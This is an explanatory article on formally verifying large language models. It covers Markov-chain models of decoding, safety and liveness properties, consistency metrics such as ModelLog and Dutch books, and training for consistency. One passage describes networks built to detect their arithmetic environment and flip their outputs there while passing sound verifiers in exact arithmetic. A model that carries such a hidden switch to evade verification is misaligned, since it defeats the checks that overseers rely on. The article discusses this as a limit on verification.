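# Formal verification of consistency and recovery properties for large language models

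## What a proof about a language model says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers rely on it where failure is intolerable, as in avionics and medical devices, and researchers have been extending it to neural networks for about a decade. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to verify because they are enormous, they usually pick their words partly at random, and hardly anyone has written down exactly what a good answer is. Three requirements are close enough to logic to be worth trying to prove: a model's answers should not contradict one another, it should decline or flag an input that contradicts itself, and it should return to acceptable behaviour after going wrong. Proving any of these first requires a mathematical object that represents the model.

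### From text to a Markov chain

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and it has to hold the prompt, any earlier conversation and whatever part of the response already exists. From the text in the window the network computes one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

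p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is an adjustable setting, the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | look up order | escalate case | ask to clarify | deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
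| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The percentages are rounded. Every row uses the same logits and differs only in temperature. A higher temperature moves probability from the most likely token to less likely ones.

A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so this agent always looks up the order. Sampled decoding draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the agent denies the request about once in fifty tries. (Software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, because applying it literally would mean dividing by zero.) With either method, the software adds the new token to the text and the network computes new scores. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

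Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability because the exponential in its formula is never zero. Under plain sampling, every text that the vocabulary can spell and the length limit allows therefore has some chance of following any prompt. The claim "this model never produces X" is then false for any such X, whatever the network's weights. A provable claim can instead bound the probability of X, or it can assume greedy decoding, a filter around the model, or a sampling method that excludes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the k most likely tokens and sets the probability of the rest to zero.

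A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that any model of this kind is a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit in the context window. Each move appends a token with the probability the model gives it, and drops the oldest token if the window is already full. With a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The chain can move from 01 only to 010 or 011. Since 011 fills the window, the next move drops its first 0 and leads to either 110 or 111.

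For a model that small, one can write down every transition probability. Zekri and colleagues trained a miniature GPT-style network on a string of 40 binary digits, prompted it with the possible texts and read off the full 14-by-14 table. This table fully describes how the model behaves. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they estimate that the table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries. Nobody could check a real model's chain entry by entry, but the chain is still useful for definitions and theorems, such as the theorem that it has a single long-run distribution whatever the prompt.

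The chain also describes a model writing on its own. In a conversation, the user adds text too. An agent is a program that lets a model call tools and act on the results, so databases and web pages also add text. Hydari and Iqbal therefore give an agent a wider state, made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material, the available tools and the environment, including the clock. One can still reason about moves between such states, but much of the state is outside the model, and no table gives the probabilities of what a user will type next.

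### Proofs, verifiers and benchmark scores

A proof about a system shows that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a sorting function to illustrate how proof differs from testing. A tester runs the function on a few lists, such as [3,2,2,1], and compares the results with the right answers. To verify the function, someone writes a formula, roughly "for every input list, the output is in ascending order", and a verifier checks a proof that the formula holds for all lists. A function that fails only on lists of more than a thousand items would pass any test on shorter lists, but it could not be verified.

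In that work a language model wrote the programs and the proofs, which is different from proving something about a language model. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) calls the first "LLMs for FMs" and the second "FMs for LLMs", where FM stands for formal methods. On one set of 78 programming problems, the verifier accepted about 37% of the first attempts by Wilf and colleagues' model. Each accepted program has a guarantee that covers all its inputs, but there is no guarantee about the model that wrote it.

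In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier can return true, false or unknown. It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, since a verifier that always returns unknown is sound and one that always returns true is complete. Many verifiers for neural networks are sound but incomplete. They compute an outer estimate, a set that includes every output the network could produce over a set of inputs and possibly other outputs too. If everything in the estimate is acceptable, so is the network. If part of it is unacceptable, the network may be at fault or the estimate may be too loose, and the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, calls a "don't know" state.

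Szász and colleagues observe that, under these definitions, a search for counterexamples that returns true when it finds none is a complete verifier, because a true property has no counterexamples. It is not sound, because the search can miss one. A perfect benchmark score has the same weakness when it is treated as evidence that a model never fails, and so does a clean result from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. A model that answers a thousand questions correctly may get the next one wrong, and under sampled decoding it may get one of the same thousand wrong next time. A response that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for verification on such rare responses, which an attacker can search for. A single wrong answer on a benchmark does disprove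 the claim that the model never fails. Benchmarks can also measure things that nobody knows how to specify, which proofs cannot.

### How far a guarantee reaches

Take the requirement that a response should contain no private email address. A guarantee about it can have any of three scopes.

An all-inputs guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, which is not necessarily every possible input. For example, a proof might show that for every prompt of at most 100 tokens, the greedy response contains no private address. In research on image classifiers and similar networks, the set is usually all inputs within a small distance of one given example, and the property is that they all get the same label.

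A per-prompt guarantee gives proven bounds on the probability that a model's response to one specific prompt satisfies a property, for instance between 0.97 and 0.99. Wadhwa and colleagues compute guarantees of this kind, using a fixed computable test called an oracle to decide whether a finished response satisfies the property. The bounds account for every response the model could give to that prompt, including very rare ones, but they do not apply to other prompts, even one that differs only in the position of a comma.

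A distributional guarantee is a statistical claim that a property holds for at least a certain share of prompts from a stated distribution, such as the messages that customers sent last month. Researchers draw prompts at random from that distribution, check the property on each, and infer the minimum share with 95% confidence. The guarantee does not show that the property holds for any particular prompt, and the share does not apply to an attacker's prompts, because they are not drawn at random.

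A guarantee can be about a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or about the whole system, which also includes the filters, rules and tools around them. A guarantee about the weights remains true wherever anyone copies them. Wadhwa and colleagues want this kind of guarantee because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can remove the filters. That objection to system guarantees is much weaker for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, and a guarantee about the system may be the one that matters to those users.

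Runtime checking is an example of the system kind. *RvLLM* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets experts write rules in a simple logical language. For example, a clause of Singapore's railway law becomes "InRailway(x) => not ChewGum(x)". The program extracts facts from the text, deduces what follows and looks for contradictions. If it held back every response that broke a rule, users would never see one, however often the weights produced it. But that guarantee would depend on the extraction step, which no proof covers. In that step, a "perception agent" classifies whether, for instance, the text describes someone chewing gum on a train.

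### The logical form of the three properties

A run of a system is the sequence of states it passes through. If the system stops, by convention its last state repeats forever. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. (The word "safety" here has nothing to do with harm.) If a run violates a safety property, there is a definite point by which the violation has occurred, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every partial run has some continuation that satisfies it. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction is useful because the two kinds require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds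 an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

Correct rejection is a condition on a single run. Suppose the prompt is "Ann is taller than Bo, Bo is taller than Cy, and Cy is taller than Ann. Who is tallest?" The premises cannot all be true, so the model should flag them, and a reader can judge from this transcript alone whether it did. Formally, the property requires that in every run, the response rejects the input if and only if the input is contradictory. This is a safety property, which a finished response violates if it names someone as the tallest here or rejects a consistent question. A model that never finished its response would satisfy this property, so the specification must also require that responses end, which is a liveness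 property.

The three comparisons can also be split across separate conversations that each begin with the same document about Ann, Bo and Cy. The model is asked in the first whether Ann is taller than Bo, in the second whether Bo is taller than Cy, and in the third whether Cy is taller than Ann. If it answers yes each time, any two of the answers can be true together but all three cannot, and no single transcript contains the inconsistency. Consistency across conversations is therefore a hyperproperty, as defined in Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), rather than a property of runs in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of the system's runs is one of those sets.

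They call a property k-safety when at most k finite runs are enough to show a violation, as three are here. They prove that a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side, so in principle the invariant method can be applied to the combined system. Three copies of the 14-state chain have 14³ = 2,744 joint states, however, and even a single copy of a real model was already too large for the method. If all three questions come up in one conversation, the contradiction occurs within one run and ordinary safety is enough, but this is a different test because its earlier answers are then part of the model's input.

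Adding a probability can turn a condition on single runs into a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider classify a bound on mean response time over all runs as a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. "The model rejects this prompt with probability at least 0.99" is also a hyperproperty. Rejection is a condition on single runs only if the model must reject the prompt on every run.

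A recovery property requires that, from some point in a run onwards, every state is acceptable. Suppose an assistant adds up an invoice wrongly in its third reply, uses the wrong total in its fourth, corrects it in its fifth and keeps to the right figure from then on. This run satisfies the property despite the earlier errors. Clarkson and Schneider give this pattern as an example of liveness. No finite transcript can refute the property, because the assistant might still correct the error in the next reply. Adding a deadline, such as "within five replies of the error", makes it a safety property, so a tester can catch a violation.

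### The specification and the machine

A proof guarantees only that a system meets its specification. The sorting formula above, "the output is in ascending order", is true of a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. A person has to notice the omission and also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Similarly, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything satisfies a consistency requirement. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that the usual software verification tools establish that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures the intent. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of methods for checking model reasoning, finds the same gap even in the most rigorous scheme it covers, where the proof checker Lean verifies each step but a language model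 wrote the statements being proved.

A guarantee also depends on the mathematical model of the system, and the Markov chain of texts differs slightly from real machines. In this model, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, ran one fixed prompt with greedy decoding alongside different requests on the server. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output first differed from the solo run at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, and among 128 mixed prompts, it matched. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds significant differences in responses when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*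 attributes the problem to rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of additions. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. A small change in the logits can swap the top two tokens, which changes everything after them. The next token therefore depends on the server's load as well as the text in the window. Either the proof has to account for the load or engineers have to remove its influence, which Thinking Machines propose to do by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size.

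An adversary can make the gap much wider. Szász and colleagues built classifier networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic they run on. For example, in double precision with rounding downwards, evaluating from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network can use a difference like this as a switch that flips its classifications in the chosen environment, while it behaves well in exact arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including ones with valid soundness proofs, because those proofs apply to the network in exact arithmetic and the deployed network computes a different function.

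## Logical consistency: what it means for answers not to contradict one another

A model's answers to a specified set of related questions are logically consistent if they can all be true together. Checking this first requires choosing one of several possible definitions of the model's answer to a question.

### What counts as an answer

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask a model a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and look at the most likely next token. They record the statement as true for the model if that token is "yes" or "true", as false if it is "no" or "false", and as "undetermined" otherwise. Under this test, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2 70B contradicted itself. It answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

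Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first token reveals little about the answer. An evaluator can instead read the final answer from one greedily decoded response, or sample many responses and take the majority answer. The results can differ because greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may end in "no" even when most sampled responses end in "yes".

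One can also use the probability of "yes", read either as a degree of belief or as the frequency of "yes" under sampled decoding. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation. As degrees of belief, these are consistent because they sum to 1. As frequencies, they mean that if the model is asked about the statement in one conversation and its negation in another, its answers will contradict each other 42% of the time, with yes to both in 21% of cases and no to both in another 21%. Under greedy decoding, the model always says yes to the statement and no to its negation, which is consistent.

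Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Coherent probabilities can still lead to inconsistent greedy answers. If exactly one of three suspects is guilty and a model gives each a one-third probability of guilt, its greedy answer is "no" for every suspect, and one of those answers must be false.

Measured consistency also depends on how the tester obtains the model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 pairs of questions about short texts. Each pair asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", so the two probabilities should sum to 1. When the probabilities were taken from the model's first token, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, mostly because it was too low. In 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for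 both questions. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers instead, the average difference fell to 0.122, and the sum was more often too high. Since the weights and questions were the same, a specification has to name the method of obtaining the probabilities as well as the model.

Whether these answers are beliefs is a separate question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not match "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) goes further and uses agreement across contexts to estimate what a model's internal knowledge supports. A proof need not settle the question, since its specification can be about outputs alone.

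### The constraints

A handful of constraints do most of the work in this field:

| Constraint | Example | Yes/no answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A: an albatross is a bird; not A: an albatross is not a bird | exactly one "yes" | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Implication | A: an albatross is a bird; B: an albatross is an animal | never "yes" to A and "no" to B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Transitivity | A: a golden retriever is a dog; B: every dog is a mammal; C: a golden retriever is a mammal | never "yes" to A and B and "no" to C | P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
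| Mutual exclusion | A: Paris is in France; B: Paris is in Germany | at most one "yes" | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 |
| Paraphrase | A and B: the same claim in different words | the same answer | P(A) = P(B) |

Every probability distribution satisfies the conditions in the last column, so a model that breaks one is incoherent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use ten such conditions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One is that P(A) times P(B given A) must equal P(A and B).

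The constraints relate statements, but a tester has to ask questions in ordinary language, where "not" can do more than negate. English speakers can hear "Is the label not X?" as a leading question, so Li and colleagues put "Is it true that" in front. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that a negated question can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. A model that answers "yes" to both a statement and its negation may therefore just be agreeable. The word "if" causes even more trouble. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested whether models accept B to the degree that they accept A and "if A then B", but treated the results as exploratory because everyday conditionals don't behave like those in formal logic.

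### Wrong answers and empty answers

A model that places Paris in Germany and denies that it is in France satisfies every constraint in the table. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The definition is right to count both as consistent, because accuracy is a separate requirement that needs its own specification.

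If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a tester can know this without knowing which one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test models where the right answer is unavailable. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

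A harder case is a model that answers "I don't know" to every question and passes because it asserts nothing. If the tester counts "I don't know" as "no", the same model fails every negation test, which seems equally wrong.

The numerical version of this model gives every statement a probability of 0.5. Paleka and colleagues point out that it passes several of their checks, including negation and paraphrase. In total, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional probability check, for example, because P(A) × P(B given A) is 0.25, but the model gives "A and B" 0.5. A varied enough set of questions can therefore catch a model that always answers 0.5, but no set can catch one that always answers "I don't know". The specification also has to require the model to answer a minimum share of questions or reach a minimum accuracy. It should still let the model decline when that is correct,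 such as when a question's premises contradict each other.

### Why the family of questions has to be finite

Ideally, a model's answers would never contradict one another. Its yes/no answers to statements that combine simple facts with "and", "or" and "not" are consistent if the simple facts can be marked true or false so that every accepted statement is true and every rejected one is false. Deciding whether such a marking exists is the propositional satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a proposed marking is quick, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time on the hardest cases, and 300 facts allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ markings. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is also NP-complete.

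Modern satisfiability solvers handle many large practical cases, so this obstacle alone might be manageable. But first-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between things, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. A language model can also produce an unlimited number of sentences, and someone would have to translate each of them into logic.

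Looking for contradictions only within small groups of statements takes less computation. Dragonevskiy shows that, for a fixed k, the work of checking groups of at most k statements grows only polynomially with the number of statements. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which a computer can handle. But this method misses contradictions that appear only in larger groups. If six people stand in a ring and a model claims that each is taller than the next, the six claims are contradictory even though any five of them can be true together. A verifier that checked only triples and then certified the whole set would be complete but not sound.

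A workable specification lists a finite set of questions. For example, it might take 1,000 facts, fix the wording of one question about each fact and one about its negation, and require the model's greedy answers to the two questions to differ.

### ModelLog

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelLog, a framework for scoring such families. The paper applies it to base models, which have been trained only to continue text, without the further training that produces a chatbot.

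ModelLog starts from prediction events. One such event is that "dog" is a valid next word after "A golden retriever is a". The event is either true or false, and ModelLog needs a probability for it. The raw probability of the token is a poor choice, because "dog", "breed" and "mammal" are all valid and have to share the total. ModelLog therefore raises the probability according to how many plausible continuations there are. It takes the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability, computes their entropy H, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and multiplies the odds of the token by e^H. (The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p).)

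Richardson and colleagues illustrate this with the word "airplane", which should be valid after "A computer is not an" and invalid after "A computer is an". A very small model, SmolLM2-135M, gives it raw probabilities of 0.0055 and 0.00003. They report adjusted values of 0.58 and 0.001, but their formula, with their own values of H (3.97 and 4.11), gives about 0.23 and 0.002. The value for the valid completion is still much higher, but the recalculated values fail the scoring rule described below, while the reported ones pass.

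The next step is to write the constraint as a logical formula over events and compute its probability by weighted model counting. This means listing every combination of true and false, multiplying the probabilities within each combination, and adding up the combinations that satisfy the formula. Take a statement x with probability 0.9 whose negation has probability 0.8:

| x | not x | Probability | Exactly one true? |
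|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | no |

Exactly one is true with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

Some formulas are easy to satisfy by luck, so ModelLog compares this figure with a chance baseline B, the probability of the formula when every event has probability 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 for "exactly one", 0.75 for an implication, which only one combination in four violates, and 0.875 for transitivity. The score is

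ρ = (P(formula) − B) / (1 − B)

A score of 1 means the model satisfies the constraint with certainty, and 0 means it does only as well as chance. In the example, ρ = (0.26 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.48. The worst possible score is −1 for "exactly one", −3 for an implication and −7 for transitivity, so average scores on different constraints are not directly comparable. The model that gives everything 0.5 scores 0 on every constraint, which resolves one of the awkward cases above.

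### What ModelLog found

Richardson and colleagues also built a benchmark, ProbCT, from two databases of facts, WordNet and YAGO. They tested 12 base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, on between 307 and 975 examples per constraint. The table gives the percentage of examples on which a model beat the chance baseline, for the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusion (kinds) | Exclusion (places) |
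|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

On negation, all 12 models scored between 15.9% and 23.1%. A model beats the baseline on an "exactly one" constraint like this when it gives one event a probability above 0.5 and the other a probability below 0.5. In roughly four out of five pairs, the models instead accepted the same word both with and without "not", or rejected it both times. Random guessing would score higher. Richardson and colleagues also tried two other ways of adjusting the token probabilities, and no model exceeded 24% with either. The scores for places depend much more on the adjustment.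 Gemma-3-12B rises from 23.8% to 59.4% if the adjustment counts plausible tokens instead of using their entropy.

The most surprising result is that transitivity and implication fall as models grow, and one of the paper's examples largely explains it. The prompt is "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", and the constraint is that if "flea" is valid, so is "insect". The 270M model gives "flea" 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, for a ρ of 0.94. The 12B model gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, for a ρ of −2.21. The small model passes largely because it doesn't identify the flea, and an implication with a false premise is true. The large model does identify it, which leaves little probability for "insect". The adjustment is meant to correct for this competition, but when one word dominates, H is close to zero and the adjustment has almost no effect. Nothing in this example suggests that the larger model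 would answer no if asked whether fleas are insects, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Another of their tests supports this reading, at least for the Gemma family. They replaced each constraint with the requirement that the model accept all the true statements in the example, so ignorance no longer raised the score. Gemma's transitivity score then rose slightly with size, from 40.8% at 270M to 45.1% at 12B, but Llama's still fell, from 64.5% to 51.3%.

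The exclusion tests require more than consistency. A model must accept exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", so it fails if it rejects both, even though the two rejections do not contradict each other.

### The independence assumption

ModelLog's weighted model counting multiplies probabilities, which treats the events as independent. Richardson and colleagues defend this as a deliberate abstraction, since each event comes from a separate query. Multiplying is exactly right if the probabilities are the chances of sampled answers in separate conversations, but it can give badly wrong results if they are degrees of belief.

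Suppose a model has narrowed an animal down to a spaniel or a cat, each with probability 0.5. "It is a spaniel" and "it is a dog" then both have probability 0.5, and the first implies the second in both cases. ModelLog multiplies the probability of "spaniel" (0.5) by the probability of "not a dog" (0.5), which gives a 25% chance of a spaniel that is not a dog, and so assigns the implication a probability of 0.75. This equals the baseline, so ρ = 0 even though the model satisfies the implication perfectly.

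A high ρ requires confidence as well as consistency on negation too. If a model coherently assigns probability p to a statement and 1 − p to its negation, ρ is (2p − 1)². For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, ρ is 0.16, and it reaches 1 only when the model is certain.

One can drop the independence assumption and calculate the best result that the probabilities allow. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, both events must hold at least 70% of the time, so exactly one holds at most 30% of the time, which is well below the baseline. In the flea example, the implication can hold at most 20% of the time. These two scores are therefore low with or without independence, but the spaniel's score of 0 depends on it, because that implication could hold anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time.

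### Negation in stronger models

ProbCT tests small models on completing sentences, but people mostly use large models that answer questions. Language models had trouble with negation long before either appeared. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) note that BERT, Google's 2018 model, completed both "A beagle is a type of ..." and "A beagle is not a type of ..." with "dog". They use CondaQA, a benchmark that asks the same question about several edited versions of a passage. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, answered 54.1% of the questions correctly, but got every version right in only 13.6% of groups.

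Recent chat models still make a similar mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight of them questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases (about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna). This was more common when the model was more confident of the original answer. In four of the open models, Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" to components that suppress "Madrid" and others that promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris". When the suppression is too weak, the model still answers "Madrid". However, the negated question is an odd one, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

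Yes/no questions leave less room for that, and results on them are better. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and the sum was off by 0.064 on average. They also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met this condition almost exactly. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had predicted that models' probabilities for a statement and its negation would sum to less than 1. Qwen's first-token probabilities fit that prediction, while Jev's tend to sum to more than 1.

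A model that handles negation consistently can still be inconsistent in other ways. Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied to each item. The three probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 for 159 of 160 items.

### Forecasters and Dutch books

Consistency checks suit forecasting well because they can test a model's probabilities before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. They count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, about what a bettor could make from a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The same error allows a larger profit when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, the sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed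 profit is about 0.057.

By this standard, o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on questions from prediction markets. Some checks also predicted accuracy well. Across the forecasters tested, failures on the conditional-probability check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on market questions. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on questions made from news articles, so that check does not reliably predict accuracy.

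Andrews and Sarkar use a similar measure on newer models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens, and Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. The test needs no independence assumption. In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each part and sells a third of a unit of the whole makes about 0.011 in every outcome.

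Fifteen models each answered 14 such questions about each of 100 stock-days, with every question in its own conversation. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so no model was fully coherent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two. Accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

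Follow-up tests on GPT-OSS-120B show where its incoherence comes from. Random sampling explains little of it, since 95% of the answers were identical across five repeats. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased the incoherence, as did adding questions that linked two stocks or several days. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model contradicts itself across separate conversations, but it can evidently answer consistently when it gets the questions together.

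### Training for consistency

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training leaves such contradictions in place. Suppose half the writers in a training corpus assert a claim and half deny it, and that 90% of the first group write formally and 90% of the second informally. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.9 after a formal question and 0.1 after an informal one. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model's predictions are already perfect. To the objection that this is rational because style is evidence about who is writing, Dragonevskiy replies that a user's style is no evidence about the claim. That seems right for a model meant to answer questions.

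Calanzone and colleagues train the model directly for consistency. They compute the probability that a constraint holds by weighted model counting, as ModelLog does, and train the model to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, known as the semantic loss. For example, one constraint might be that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to "flower" and 0.4 to "mortal", the implication fails with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. Weighted model counting is at least as hard as satisfiability in general, but their constraints are small, and compiling a formula and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.

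Training can lower this loss by raising the probability of "mortal" or by lowering that of "flower", so Calanzone and colleagues also supply known facts. They report that their models were more consistent than models that rely on an external solver. They also report that, when training facts were few, their models were more factual and consistent than models given ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on a training set in which about 90% of the statements were false, the model labelled almost any statement "false".

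Training for consistency alone can produce the two awkward models described earlier. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, with a penalty for the guaranteed profit it offered to bettors. On new statements, the median profit from negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed answers were 0.5 for every statement, and others were confident, mutually consistent and unrelated to the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy on known facts mostly fixed this. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard, with accuracy slightly above that of models trained on the facts alone. When Dragonevskiy moved to a model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed.

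Better scores after such training do not prove consistency. Semantic loss is a penalty that training balances against other goals, and a model with a small penalty can still violate the constraint. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) contrasts semantic loss with methods that build the constraint into the prediction step. Under plain sampling, two separate answers also have some chance of contradicting each other, because softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability.

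The scores also come from a sample of questions, and improvement on some constraints does not necessarily extend to others. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its probabilities until they are consistent with one another. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts did not become reliably more accurate.

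Testing amounts to proof when the specification lists a finite set of questions in exact words and assumes greedy decoding on hardware that always gives the same output, because one can then run every question and check every constraint. For 1,000 facts and their negations, that takes 2,000 runs. The result is an all-inputs guarantee for the listed questions, but it does not cover reworded questions or a retrained model.

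## Correct rejection of conflicting inputs

A model handles conflicting inputs correctly if it flags every input whose premises or instructions conflict, and no others. It can flag a conflict by declining to answer because of it, or by pointing it out and answering as far as possible.

Both halves of this definition are necessary. A model that refuses everything never misses a conflict but also rejects every sensible question, while a model that answers everything misses every conflict. A test must therefore include both conflicting and conflict-free inputs, and report the share of conflicting inputs that the model flags along with its false-flag rate, the share of conflict-free inputs that it flags.

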